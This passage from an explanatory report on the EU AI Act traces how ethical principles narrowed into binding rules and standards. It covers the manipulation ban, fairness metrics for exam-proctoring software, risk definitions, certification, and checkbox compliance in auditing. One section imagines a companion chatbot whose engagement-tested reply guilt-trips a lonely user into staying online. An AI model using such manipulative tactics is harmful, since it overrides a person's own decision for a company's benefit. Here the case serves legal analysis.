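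The second paragraph undid much of this. Providers of high-risk systems would have complied with the principles "by means of" the requirements in Articles 8 to 15. For other systems, companies could turn to existing provisions, harmonised standards or codes of conduct, "without creating new obligations under this Regulation". It is hard to see what an authority could have punished under a duty that created no new obligations. For high-risk systems, the paragraph might even have done harm, because a company that met the articles would have met the principles by definition, and critics could no longer have used the principles to show what the articles missed.

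Paragraph 3 of Article 4a would probably have achieved more than the best-efforts duty. It would have obliged the Commission to write the principles into its requests for harmonised standards, and the standards bodies to treat them as "outcome-based objectives". A committee drafting a standard on human oversight would then have had to consider whether people could really control the system, as well as which documents the provider should keep. Fessenko expected Article 4a to move compliance from "process-bound" to "more effect-driven". That seems too hopeful about the best-efforts duty, but it fits paragraph 3 quite well.

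Article 4a survived until late in the negotiations. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a note of 24 November 2023 by the Presidency (the member state chairing the Council), prepared governments for the last trilogue on 6 December. Its table comparing the rival drafts includes Article 4a word for word, apparently in the column for the Presidency's own compromise proposals, with a red mark for points still open. The note records no objection to the article and does not list it among the twelve topics for political discussion. Less than four months later, Parliament adopted the Act without Article 4a, while the neighbouring Article 4b, on AI literacy, became a binding duty. It remains unclear who asked for Article 4a to be removed, and why.

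The Act replaces Parliament's article with a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles of an EU law. *Recital 27*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, refers to the "seven non-binding ethical principles for AI" developed by the expert group. Courts may use a recital to interpret an article, but a recital alone cannot impose a duty. The definitions in Recital 27 follow Parliament's article almost word for word, but "shall be developed and used" has become "are developed and used". The recital restores accountability to the list but does not define it. Parliament's instruction to the standards bodies has become an invitation, and they "are encouraged to take into account, as appropriate" the principles.

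Parliament's transparency principle included informing "users" about what a system can and cannot do, but the recital also changes "users" to "deployers". The Act defines a deployer as anyone who uses an AI system other than for private purposes, so a person who talks to a chatbot at home is not one. The drafters may have changed the word only for consistency, because Parliament itself had replaced "user" with "deployer" in most other places, but the principle now omits the people who arguably need the information most.

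The recital accurately calls the seven principles non-binding, since the 2019 guidelines never bound anyone. Compared with 2019, the principles gained a place in the preamble of a law and lost no legal force. They lost force only compared with Parliament's draft. The recital also calls them "principles", although the expert group had reserved that word for its four general values and called these seven "requirements". By 2024, "requirements" referred to the obligations in Articles 8 to 15, which a company could be fined for not meeting.

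Three different provisions have been numbered Article 4a, which can confuse anyone who looks up this history. Parliament's version set out general principles. The Council's 2022 draft used the number for a provision on general-purpose AI, and today's Article 4a covers the use of sensitive data to check for bias. Commentary from 2023 that praises or regrets "Article 4a" almost always refers to Parliament's version.

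### Manipulation, draft by draft

The principle of human autonomy led to one of the Act's bans. PANELFIT's *Human agency and oversight* quotes the 2019 guidelines, which say that "AI systems should support human autonomy and decision-making". A system can fail to do that in many ways, such as by making it hard to find the option a person is looking for. The Commission's 2021 proposal covered only a small part of this principle, and later drafts changed both the techniques the ban covers and the harm it requires.

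| Draft | Techniques | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Commission, April 2021 | Subliminal techniques, used in order to distort behaviour | Physical or psychological, caused or likely |
| Council, December 2022 | Subliminal techniques that aim to distort behaviour or have that effect | Physical or psychological, caused or reasonably likely |
| Parliament, June 2023 | Subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with that aim or effect, if they appreciably impair a person's ability to make an informed decision | Significant harm of any kind, caused or likely |
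| Final Act, 2024 | As in Parliament's draft | Significant harm of any kind, caused or reasonably likely |

A subliminal technique is one that people cannot consciously perceive, such as an image flashed too fast to see. Few real products work that way, so the ban proposed in 2021 would have caught very little. Parliament's version extended the ban to deception and to manipulation that people can perceive, and negotiators had provisionally accepted this wording by November 2023, according to the Presidency's note. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* stresses that the final ban applies even where nobody intended to manipulate.

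The word "significant" sets a higher bar for harm than the earlier drafts did, but the harm no longer has to be physical or psychological, so a system that tricks someone into a ruinous purchase can now fall under the ban. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) came out on 4 February, two days after the ban began to apply. BusinessWorld's *EU lays out guidelines on misuse of AI* reported that under these guidelines websites may not use AI to trick users into spending money. A Commission official told reporters that the guidelines "are not legally binding", but until a court has ruled on the article, a cautious company is unlikely to ignore them. For now, the Commission's staff therefore have more say than anyone over what manipulation means in practice.

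The final text is clearly stronger than the 2021 proposal, but it still treats manipulation as a way of causing harm. Under the guidelines' principle of autonomy, manipulation is wrong because it bypasses a person's own judgement, even if the person ends up better off. Suppose a fitness app invents a health scare to get a user to exercise more. The user gets fitter but loses a choice, which is wrong on the principle of autonomy. It is probably lawful under Article 5, because bypassing the user's judgement is only one of the conditions for a breach and no significant harm follows.

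### A chatbot that asks its user to stay

A companion chatbot, an app that offers conversation and affection, is a good case for the differing-answers test. Imagine a night porter who has moved to a city where they know nobody. On evenings off, the porter talks to the app and says goodnight at eleven. The app replies that it will be lonely and asks what it did wrong. The porter feels guilty and stays another half hour. The company had tested a dozen replies to "goodnight" and chosen the one that kept users on the app longest.

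The app violates the 2019 principle on the first evening, because the porter had made a decision and the app worked to undo it for the company's benefit. In its self-assessment list, the expert group even asked developers of systems that simulate social contact whether users might become attached to the system or be manipulated.

Under Article 5, an authority has to establish that the reply is a purposefully manipulative technique, which it probably is, given how the company chose it. The authority also has to show that the porter made a decision they would not otherwise have made, which they did. It is less clear that the reply appreciably impaired the porter's ability to make an informed decision, because the porter knows that the app is a machine and can see what it is asking. The app has met its duty to disclose that it is a machine, which may even help the company's defence. Significant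 harm is the hardest element to establish. Half an hour of lost sleep is not significant, but six months of it might be, with the porter turning down invitations from colleagues to stay at home with the app. On the first evening and for some time afterwards, the app violates the principle but arguably not Article 5.

A separate ban on exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation looks more promising at first. A lawyer could argue that having no friends in a new city is a social situation, although the drafters were probably thinking of situations such as extreme poverty. Parliament's draft had also included "known or predicted personality traits", which would have made the porter's case much easier. Those words are missing from the text that negotiators had agreed by November 2023, as shown in the Presidency's table.

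Once someone points out the problem, the company might commission a study of users' sleep and keep the reply as long as the average sleep loss stays small, which would mean defining manipulation by the harm threshold. Or a designer might delete the reply because people who say goodnight want to leave, without asking whether staying hurts them. A company that limits the app to one plea an evening is harder to classify. It may have decided that one plea is harmless enough to be lawful, or it may think that a friend would also ask once.

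The answer is clearer under the 2021 draft. The app would have been lawful however much harm it did, because the porter can read the plea on the screen, so it is not subliminal. Parliament's amendment did not remove the gap between the principle and the rule, but the company might now lose a case that it could not have lost under the draft.

### Bans that went further than the guidelines

While most of the requirements became narrower, the red lines that the experts had given up partly came back. The Act of 2024 prohibits eight practices, and a company cannot defend any of them by documenting that it weighed the tensions. Of the four areas that Metzinger and Bergmann had wanted to rule out, the Act bans social scoring and, with exceptions, real-time remote biometric identification by the police in public places. The exceptions include finding missing children and preventing a terrorist attack.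 The Act requires disclosure from AI systems that would otherwise hide what they are. It does not cover autonomous weapons, because it excludes military uses.

The Commission's 2021 draft banned social scoring only by public authorities and those acting for them. Parliament removed this restriction, and the final ban also covers private companies.

Elsewhere the member states held Parliament back. Parliament had added bans on biometric categorisation (using people's faces or bodies to sort them by traits such as ethnic origin), predictive policing, emotion recognition and the mass collection of facial images from the internet, and had deleted every exception for the police. In a note of November 2023, the Presidency said that in return for a deal it would accept the ban on collecting facial images, a ban on emotion recognition "only at the workplace and in educational institutions", and limited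 bans on biometric categorisation and predictive policing. Practices that it would not ban could go on the list of high-risk uses. The two sides were negotiating over how many practices to ban, and neither disputed what the principle of autonomy or dignity meant.

The EU has since added to the list. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), the regulation of July 2026 was the first formal amendment of the Act. It prohibits "nudifier" apps, which produce sexual images of real people without their consent, and AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The bans were still an open topic when negotiators met in late April, as a note by the Council of the EU (2026) shows. The European Parliament approved the final text in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. (Lawyers do not count them alike. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation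 on AI* (2026) finds two new prohibitions, while the Commission's overview, with nine prohibited practices in all, evidently treats them as one.)

A ban on nudifier apps, unlike the postponed high-risk requirements, does not need technical standards, because providers can understand how to comply without them. The ban is much narrower than the principle of human dignity behind it, but within its scope it is stricter than anything in the guidelines, which called dignity absolute but listed no use of AI that violates it.

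### Why the text narrowed

The drafts are consistent with three explanations. Legislators may have cut the principles down to make them enforceable, to fit the product safety law they had chosen to write, or to reach a deal.

Some of the qualifying words are there to make the rules enforceable. In the preamble of its proposal, the Commission called for training data to be "free of errors and complete". This is reasonable as an aim, but every large data set contains errors, so an authority that took the words literally could have fined every provider in Europe. Parliament changed them to "appropriately vetted for errors and as complete as possible". The ban on manipulation has a harm threshold for a similar reason. Advertisers also try to influence people's decisions, and a ban backed by heavy fines needs some way of leaving ordinary advertising alone. Parliament raised the threshold to "significant"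 harm in the same amendment that widened the range of techniques covered, probably on purpose.

Ease of enforcement does not explain which of the seven requirements became binding. Electricity consumption is far easier to measure than the quality of human oversight, so if legislators had kept only the requirements they could check, the Act would contain strict rules on energy and a voluntary code on oversight.

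Bargaining clearly shaped the later drafts. Besides the bans, the Presidency's note covers Parliament's demand that every deployer of a high-risk system first assess the effects on fundamental rights. The Presidency told the governments that they would have to accept some form of this to get an agreement, and proposed to make it "relatively light and easy to comply with". It suggested limiting the duty to public bodies and private providers of services of general interest, but did not argue that a wider duty would be unenforceable. Such bargaining explains the reach of many provisions, but it came too late to explain the basic choice of which ethical requirements became binding, since the White Paper had left societal and environmental well-being off its list of binding requirements more than three years before the trilogues began.

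That selection fits the product safety model best. Fessenko describes the proposal as "essentially" conceived as a product safety regulation. The preamble that Parliament adopted in March 2024, printed in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), ties the high-risk rules to the EU's general framework for product legislation. Such laws set how safe a product must be before it can be sold, and place most of the duties on its maker. Engineers can build robustness, logging and a stop button into a single system, but the effects of AI on the climate or on democracy come from thousands of systems together, none of which needs to be defective. The model also helps to explain why most of the information goes to the company that buys the system, much as the instructions for a crane go to the building firm rather than the people walking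 underneath.

The Commission's choice of model was political. EU data protection law includes fairness and transparency among its general principles, and authorities can fine companies for breaching them. A binding Article 4a for AI would therefore have been legally possible too, if its drafters had left out the promise to create no new obligations.

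## Fairness and risk in technical standards and certificates

Article 10 of the AI Act requires "appropriate measures" against bias but gives no method for measuring it. Assessors need more specific criteria for judging a product, and the committees that write technical standards are responsible for supplying them.

### From a value to something an assessor can check

Some software watches students through their webcams during online exams and flags possible cheating, a use that Annex III treats as high-risk. A company that sells such software might promise in a charter to treat all students fairly. Before an assessor can check this, somebody has to decide which groups of students to compare, what to count in each group, how large a difference to accept, and which records the company must keep. Each decision can leave out part of what fairness means. For example, a check that compares students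 only by age and sex will miss software that mistakes facial tics for cheating.

In European standards, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation, "may" a permission and "can" a possibility, as Bisconti and Galisai explain in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026). A company can ignore a recommendation and still conform, so a committee can mention fairness throughout a standard without giving an assessor anything to enforce.

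What to count is the hardest decision. ISO/IEC TR 24027, a 2021 report on bias from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, lists several measures of fairness, according to Gornet. Three of them give conflicting verdicts on the exam software in this invented example:

| | Students under 25 | Students 25 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Took the exam | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Cheated | 100 | 40 |
| Cheated and flagged | 80 | 32 |
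| Honest but flagged | 45 | 48 |
| All flagged | 125 | 80 |

The software catches 80% of the cheaters in both groups and wrongly flags 5% of the honest students in both. It therefore satisfies equalised odds, which requires these two rates to be the same for each group. It fails demographic parity, which requires it to flag the same share of each group, because it flags 12.5% of the younger students and 8% of the older ones. It also fails predictive parity, which requires a flag to be equally reliable for both groups, because 36% of the flagged younger students and 60% of the flagged older ones are honest.

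Better tuning would not remove the conflict. If two groups cheat at different rates and the software makes mistakes at the same rate in both, its flags will be less reliable in the group that cheats less. A committee could settle the matter by requiring one measure, but Gornet points out that the requirement may be only that companies "shall choose the best metric in their context". An assessor can then check that the company chose a measure and gave reasons. The company may well choose equalised odds, which its software passes, and there are reasonable arguments for that choice, but it would still be interpreting fairness for itself, much as it did under its charter.

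### Fairness in 42 standards

Gornet first looked at what the charters meant by fairness, to see how standards bodies had interpreted it. Two much-cited charters never define it, but the 2019 guidelines of the High-Level Expert Group, the Montréal Declaration on responsible AI and UNESCO's 2021 recommendation all include three aspects: avoiding bias, making systems accessible to everyone, and involving the people a system affects in its development. For the exam software, accessibility would mean that students with disabilities can use it, and participation might mean asking students before a college buys it.

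Gornet then searched the Alan Turing Institute's database of more than 400 AI standards, and added documents from the standards bodies' websites and a few known from elsewhere. This produced 42 standards, published or planned by March 2025, that dealt with at least one of the three aspects. For each, Gornet recorded how central fairness was, which aspects the standard covered, and whether it set requirements or only gave information such as definitions.

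Most of the fairness standards dealt with bias, and only one, a British document that is not limited to AI, was mainly about accessibility. Gornet attributes this focus on bias partly to the engineers who write standards, since machine learning researchers have studied bias for years but know little about accessibility or participation. The AI Act reinforced the focus by translating fairness, in Article 10, into requirements for representative data and bias detection. The Commission then requested standards on those topics but none on accessibility or participation, although both appear elsewhere in the Act.

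The focus on data also leaves out some causes of bias. Gornet cites research showing that models trained on perfectly balanced data can still be biased. The exam company could train its software on the right proportion of students of every age and background, and the software would still be unfair to some of them if its designers had decided to treat looking away from the screen as suspicious.

Gornet found that the 42 standards mostly described fairness in general terms rather than reducing it to a number. Almost half set requirements, but these were broad, and more of them concerned governance, such as carrying out a risk assessment, than system design. None of the standards set a threshold for a measure of fairness. Many listed fairness alongside transparency, human oversight and other desirable properties, with little more technical detail than the charters. Gornet concludes that standards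 bodies are "playing it safe". They lack the legitimacy to set limits on matters of fundamental rights, and general wording is easier to agree on while the technology is changing quickly.

Microsoft's 2022 internal standard fits this explanation. Gornet found it more technically detailed than a comparable German document, with instructions to collect extra data where there are gaps and to work with members of at-risk groups. Microsoft did not have to find wording that rival companies and national delegations would all accept.

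As fairness moved from charters into standards, it became narrower but not much more precise. Gornet warns that companies can follow such standards by documenting risks and checking a few basic steps, without changing what they do. This would matter more in a harmonised standard, because following even a vague one gives a company a legal presumption of conformity, which following a charter does not.

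A standard can be concrete without setting a threshold. In December 2024 the American engineering association IEEE published a standard on bias, IEEE 7003, which Gornet calls the most comprehensive fairness standard to date. It requires a company to keep a "bias profile", a record of how it considered bias at every stage of a system's life, and to document how well its data represent the people affected. An assessor of the exam software could ask to see the entry on students with disabilities, and a blank entry would suggest that the company had not considered them.

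Many of the standards are available only for purchase, so Gornet could not read them all and labelled some from the publisher's description. Only two of the 42 came from CEN and CENELEC, which had not yet finished a harmonised standard for the Act. The study is therefore good evidence about the material the European committee could borrow from, but weaker evidence about what it will publish.

### The data needed to find bias

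All the measures in the table require the exam company to know which group each student belongs to. It probably has dates of birth, but to check whether its software wrongly flags students with a disability, it needs health data, which EU law protects as strictly as data on ethnic origin.

The current Article 4a permits the company to use such data for this check. This brings the law closer to the principle of fairness, because companies can now look for a kind of bias that they could previously only guess at. But the article creates no new duty to look for it, and doesn't specify which measure to use or how much bias is too much.

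The duty to delete the data afterwards protects the students, who did not sit an exam in order to have their medical conditions stored, but it also makes the test harder to check. An inspector who arrives a year later may find a report of the test without the underlying data, and the company would have to collect the data again to repeat the test. Because the inspector may have to rely on the report, a standard could usefully specify what it must contain.

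### Two meanings of risk

The word "risk" caused a less visible problem, because engineers and managers already had their own definition. ISO 31000, the international standard on risk management, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on the objectives of the organisation using the standard. Gornet and Maxwell explain in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* (2024) that Article 3 of the AI Act instead combines the likelihood of harm with its severity. Harm here means harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. Ho-Dac notes in *Considering Fundamental Rights in the European Standardisation of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that health and safety are classic concerns of this kind of EU product law, but fundamental rights had never appeared in it before.

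Suppose the exam software monitors 200,000 exams a year. Each year it flags 60 students who have nystagmus, a condition that makes the eyes move involuntarily, because it mistakes the movement for reading from hidden notes. These students have to resit the exam, and the company refunds their €150 fees, which comes to €9,000 a year. Redesigning the software would cost €300,000. The company's objectives are to keep its contracts with colleges and to grow, and no college has complained. The managers therefore rate the problem as minor in the risk register and accept it. If the objectives that count are the company's own, they have followed the method correctly.

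Under the Act, the same entry in the register describes students who are accused of cheating because of a disability. The size of the refund doesn't affect how serious this is. The company would have to look for ways to reduce the harm, and having a person review the video before anyone makes an accusation might be cheap enough. If the company changed neither the software nor the procedure, it would very probably fail under the Act.

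The two meanings can also diverge in the other direction. If a competitor copied the company's model, the company could lose half its customers without any student being harmed.

The probability of this harm is 0.03% across all 200,000 exams, which looks negligible, but for a student with nystagmus the harm may be close to certain. The Act's definition also leaves open whether a company may use the average, so whoever writes the standard on risk management has to decide.

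Under the ISO definition, an organisation can still make the fair treatment of students one of its objectives, which largely closes the gap with the Act. ISO/IEC 23894, the guidance on managing AI risks, includes fairness among its suggested objectives, and Gornet reports that the standard covers effects on individuals and society. But the organisation chooses its own objectives, whereas the harms covered by the Act apply whether or not a company lists them.

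The difference matters in Europe because the European bodies borrow heavily from the international ones. Gornet and Maxwell report that almost 33% of CEN's publications come from ISO and 73% of CENELEC's come from the IEC, ISO's electrical counterpart. For harmonised standards, international texts take precedence unless they cannot meet the Commission's request. The Commission's Joint Research Centre has therefore repeatedly compared existing standards with the Act's requirements. In a 2021 analysis that Gornet summarises, Nativi and De Nigris scored each standard on how well it would put a requirement into practice. The standards they found for data quality and data governance seemed only partly suitable.

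The Commission has since become more cautious about borrowed definitions. In a draft decision of January 2025, it told CEN and CENELEC to gather expertise on fundamental rights, and it set clearer limits on which definitions they could adopt. Davis and Schmidt (2025), in *Standardised bias?*, read this as an attempt to stop the two bodies from uncritically adopting ISO material that might conflict with the Act's purpose.

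### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

Companies can obtain a certificate for their work on AI without waiting for European standards. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, the policies, responsibilities and procedures through which an organisation controls its use of AI. Gornet describes its core as similar to any other management standard, with general requirements such as carrying out risk assessments. Its annexes deal with AI more specifically. Under their recommendations on data quality, the organisation "should consider the impact of bias" on the fairness of its systems and make adjustments as necessary.

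An auditor can check that the exam company has a policy on bias, that a named person is responsible for it and that the managers reviewed the risk register in March. The entry on nystagmus could even count in the company's favour, because it shows that the company identified a risk, estimated its cost and made a decision. The certificate would be accurate, although nobody would have tested how often the software wrongly flags students.

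Such a certificate still has some value, because a company that records complaints and assigns someone to read them is probably more likely to notice a fault than one that does neither. Problems arise when a college buys the software because it takes the certificate as evidence about the software. Other schemes have requirements that relate a little more closely to the product. The certification standard for AI processes from LNE, a French testing laboratory, requires a study of biases in the data and of their effects, and "debiasing algorithms" if necessary, according to Gornet. Even this standard mainly checks how the company works.

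The European committee wrote EN 18286, the harmonised standard on quality management, because ISO/IEC 42001 did not match the EU AI Act. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents it as a clearer way to show conformity, especially with Article 17, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. The difference from ISO/IEC 42001 matters for risk because the organisation now has to consider the law's requirements as well as its own goals when managing its work.

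However, EN 18286 is also a standard for how an organisation works. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) says that consumers will get stronger safeguards against "unsafe, unfair or misleading AI", and that the consumer organisation ANEC helped draft the standard from the beginning. Good procedures may well lead to safer products. But the exam company cannot use a quality management standard to determine how many false accusations are too many.

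### Who writes the standards

Between April and October 2024, Gornet and the sociologist Hélène Herman interviewed 16 experts from JTC 21, the joint committee that drafts the European AI standards. Gornet also joined one of its working groups, which was preparing the "AI trustworthiness framework", intended as the main standard for compliance with the Act. The group had 218 registered members. About three in four came from the private sector, and transnational companies alone accounted for almost a third of the group. France had 49 members and Germany 25. Partner organisations, such as those representing consumers and workers, had 12 in total. Some members only follow the discussions, so these figures do not show who drafts the standard.

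Standards bodies don't pay the experts who do the work, so participation depends heavily on whether an employer will cover their time. Large companies can send teams. Academics and people from civil society told the interviewers that they struggled to find the time and money, and many were frustrated. Others found that the work helped their business. One argued for taking part by saying "you're either on the menu or at the table". Another, who runs a small company, described telling potential clients: "We are writing the standards that will regulate you." A third explained that a company can steer requirements towards a product it is already developing.

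None of this proves that companies have weakened the standards. People who have built monitoring systems bring knowledge that philosophers lack, and the committee does include ethicists and lawyers. The interviews suggest that the wording is general because the emphasis on ethics and fundamental rights confused many of the technical specialists, who were also under pressure to deliver quickly. Gornet expected the trustworthiness framework to end up largely repeating existing ethical and legal requirements.

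Outsiders find it difficult to check how the committee reached its wording because members share minutes and lists of participants only among themselves. A reader of the finished text may therefore be unable to find out who wanted a "shall" changed to a "should". According to the European Ombudsman, the Commission told a complainant that the minutes were restricted for reasons of data protection and copyright. The EU's Court of Justice has recognised an overriding public interest in access to finished harmonised standards, but has not decided whether the same applies to drafting documents.

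A non-governmental organisation took the matter to the Ombudsman in July 2025. On 25 November 2026, the European Ombudsman (2026) found no maladministration because the Commission had taken concrete steps. Two days later, the Ombudsman publicly asked the Commission for more transparency. The Commission can run the process lawfully and properly without the public being able to follow the ethical choices made in it.

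### Whether standards bodies should settle ethical questions

Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt of the University of Oxford think standards bodies should not answer hard questions of value, or even seek a consensus on them. Gornet reports their alternative, "ethical disclosure by default". A standard would ensure that users, regulators and judges get the information they need to assess a system in context. The exam company would have to disclose all the figures in the table, and a college or a court would decide whether they were acceptable.

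Gornet agrees and adds that setting a threshold for unfairness would mean deciding how much discrimination to tolerate. Legislators and judges should make that decision, whereas a committee can reasonably decide how long a door must withstand fire. Companies that met the threshold could also claim to be "fair enough" and stop improving. Gornet and Maxwell go further and argue that no technical standard can certify respect for fundamental rights, because deciding whether someone has violated a right depends too much on the circumstances and requires a judge.

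The argument about legitimacy is strong, but without a set threshold, the exam company would be the first to decide how many wrong flags to accept, because it assesses its own product. A judge would review that decision only if a student sued, perhaps years later. Disclosure helps if the figures reach the students or someone acting for them. If the figures stay in a file that only an authority may request, the company's choice will usually stand.

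Ho-Dac, who sits on the French standards committee for AI, sees a larger role for standards. The risks that make a system high-risk include violations of fundamental rights, so a standard for reducing those risks has to take these rights into account. Ho-Dac thinks this supports the law without the legislator giving up its responsibility. This view is compatible with disclosure, since a standard can require a company to investigate the effects on disabled students without specifying which effects are acceptable.

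Teodorescu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act*, argue that the lack of measurable fairness criteria exposes companies to legal risk and deters investment. They propose a public dashboard that would show a system's scores on several measures, whether anyone has audited them, and a certificate from a standards body. Their scheme still leaves the choice of measure to whoever uses it, so it is closer to the Oxford proposal than it first appears.

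An error in the paper also shows why agreed definitions are useful. The paper defines equalised odds by the share of true cases that a system catches and the share that it misses. These always add up to 100%, so the second adds no information. The usual definition instead pairs the first with the share of non-cases that the system wrongly flags. Under the paper's definition, the exam software could wrongly flag older students at ten times the rate of younger ones and still pass. A standards committee could correct this kind of mistake without any special authority over ethics.

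Bisconti and Galisai make the best recent case for precise standards. They accept that no general standard can set performance limits for every sector, because an error rate that is tolerable in content moderation would be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. They propose a general standard that would define the tests, the records and how to report uncertainty, and sector-specific profiles that would set the limits. A profile for hospital triage could require a minimum detection rate and a check that the system's confidence estimates are equally reliable across demographic groups. A rail profile could use the same tests with different limits.

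Their examples show how much a standard can specify without a theory of fairness. It could require laboratories to repeat tests and report how much the results vary, since the same model can give different outputs for the same input. For facial recognition, it could require logs that identify the person who confirmed each match. An investigator could then find out which employee provided the "human oversight" in a particular case, which none of the charters made possible.

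The proposal is convincing about methods but less convincing about limits. Bisconti and Galisai describe how standards could work and do not claim that any published standard already works this way. A committee on education would know more about exams than JTC 21 does, but it would have no more authority to decide how many honest students a college may accuse. Gornet also wants standards for particular uses, so the disagreement is mostly about who should set the limit. If a legislature or an authority set it and the committee defined how to measure compliance, that would answer most of the objection about legitimacy. Companies might still stop improving once they reached the limit.

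### Where the standards stand in December 2026

The Commission requested the standards in May 2023, on ten topics that match the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. CEN and CENELEC missed the April 2025 deadline. In June the Commission extended it to August 2025, and they missed that too, according to the European Parliament's research service.

The delay on bias is understandable. Davis and Schmidt describe a committee that risks writing something too vague to guide anyone or too prescriptive for the variety of AI systems and social values. When they wrote in July 2025, CEN and CENELEC had approved a report on data quality and a specification on treating unwanted bias, both taken over from ISO and IEC. Neither was a full standard, and neither addressed what bias is or how to deal with it properly. The European standard on managing bias was still being drafted. The Commission had asked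 for procedures covering "proxy discrimination", where an innocent-looking feature such as a postcode stands in for something like ethnic origin. The committee therefore cannot meet the request just by checking the proportions of groups in the data.

EN 18286 progressed faster. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act* (2026) dates its adoption to 12 July 2026, and it took legal effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October. A week later, the Parliament's researchers listed all the others as still in development, including the trustworthiness framework that Gornet had followed and that the committee has since split into parts. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* (2026) is a July 2026 draft of the first part, which covers logging. The Commission had not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models and pointed companies to a code of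 practice, which gives no presumption of conformity.

The standards on easier questions are arriving first, because committees can agree on who should sign a risk assessment long before they agree on what counts as unfair. If the standard on bias is late again or inadequate, the Commission can write common specifications. If it doesn't, the exam company will have to decide for itself by 2 December 2027 which row of the table to show an inspector.

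## Checkbox compliance in audits and corporate procedures

The company that sells exam software is in much the same position as American employers were after the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which prohibited discrimination at work on grounds such as race and sex but left employers to decide how to prevent it. Researchers have spent decades studying how employers responded, and their work shows how a vague duty can lead to checkbox compliance, which means producing the documents or taking the steps a rule requires without pursuing its purpose.

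### How a policy comes to count as proof

In the late 1960s, employers found it much easier to show that they took anti-discrimination law seriously than to prove that hundreds of decisions by their managers had been fair. Some employers appointed equal opportunity officers, wrote policies against discrimination and set up grievance procedures with forms to fill in. Others copied them, and after some years a company without a grievance procedure looked careless. Employers' lawyers then cited the procedures in court as evidence that the company had not discriminated. As judges came to accept this evidence, employers had another reason to set up a procedure, whether or not it worked.

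The sociologist Lauren Edelman called this process legal endogeneity, because part of the law's content comes from the organisations that the law is supposed to control. The process does not require anyone to act in bad faith. *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) points out that most federal judges have held leading positions in organisations and represented large ones as lawyers. A formal personnel procedure probably looks to them like ordinary good management.

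In *When organizations rule* (2011), Edelman, Krieger and colleagues tested the theory on 1,024 federal court opinions in employment discrimination cases from 1965 to 1999. They took every fiftieth opinion, in date order, from a legal database. Trained law students recorded how each judge treated 45 types of policy, office and procedure. The researchers counted a judge as deferring only if the judge took a procedure as a sign of non-discrimination without examining whether it was adequate, or despite strong evidence that it wasn't. A case did not count as deference if the judge made even a brief check, so the figures are a minimum.

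In the federal trial courts, judges deferred in 20% to 30% of opinions during the 1970s and 1980s, and in over 35% by 1999. Appeals court judges deferred in no opinions before 1980, but in almost 30% by the mid-1990s. In a 1984 case, a hospital had dismissed an employee in what it called a workforce reduction, although nobody else lost their job. The trial court found race discrimination, but the appeals court overturned the finding, partly because the employee had not used the hospital's grievance procedure, which the personnel director had said would be "useless".

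Using the same opinions, Krieger and colleagues found that employees won at least part of their case 43% of the time. After controlling for the type of claim, the court, the judge's politics and other factors, each procedure that a judge deferred to was associated with a drop of about two thirds in the employee's odds of winning anything. That would reduce a 43% chance to about 20%. The drop was only slightly larger for a procedure that the judge had examined and found adequate.

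These figures do not prove that deference made employees lose. A judge may decide for the employer on other grounds and cite the grievance procedure in support. Krieger and colleagues doubt that this explains most of the pattern, because the link was strongest among liberal judges, who otherwise tended to favour employees. It was also just as strong in rulings on whether to dismiss a case before trial, where judges may not draw inferences against the employee. But weak evidence from the employee could explain both the deference and the loss, since it gives the judge less reason to look closely at the employer's procedures, and the study cannot fully rule this out. The researchers also could not know which employers had discriminated. Krieger and colleagues argue convincingly that the direction of causation matters less for the theory, since employers who read such opinions will conclude in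 either case that a procedure protects them.

A court can reasonably treat a grievance procedure as some evidence of how an employer behaves. The meaning of the law is at risk when the procedure keeps its value even after someone has shown that it doesn't work. In *Leopold v. Baccarat*, decided in New York in 2000, an employee said that a supervisor had harassed her. The company's policy told employees to report harassment to their immediate supervisor, who in this case was the alleged harasser, and did not protect them from retaliation. The judge acknowledged these defects but ruled for the company, observing that "any reasonable policy will do". (The Supreme Court had made such policies part of an employer's defence in harassment cases two years earlier, so the judge did not invent their relevance.)

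Other judges did check whether employers followed their written policies. When a power company refused to promote a woman because of its rule against employing relatives together, the court found that the company had often ignored the rule for men whose wives worked there, and she won. Some corporate procedures also work. According to research that Krieger and colleagues cite, agreements with goals and timetables for hiring or promotion increased the number of women and minority managers, while diversity training and networking programmes had little effect on it.

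### Audit as a ritual

Auditors are supposed to check whether an organisation's documents match what it does, but they often have to rely on the documents themselves. Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, explained why in *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (1997). Auditing had spread through Britain in the 1980s and 1990s from company accounts to hospitals, universities and much else. Auditors could not watch every operation or attend every lecture, so they increasingly checked whether an organisation had a system for controlling its own quality. Organisations responded by keeping records that auditors could check, as companies now do for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

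Power called such audits rituals because they reassure people even when nobody knows how much they reveal. If a scandal follows a clean audit, people usually demand more auditing. Power's book interprets British institutions and does not measure how often audits fail, and some audits plainly do catch errors and fraud. Its most useful idea here is a distinction between two ways auditing can go wrong. In decoupling, the organisation keeps records for the auditor while the real work goes on as before. In colonisation, the records change the work because staff begin to value what the auditor can check.

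Only colonisation changes what a principle means to the people who apply it. For example, a nurse might consider a patient well treated because the form on patient dignity is complete. An auditor who reads only the form cannot distinguish that nurse from one who fills it in but thinks it is pointless.

### New York's law on hiring software

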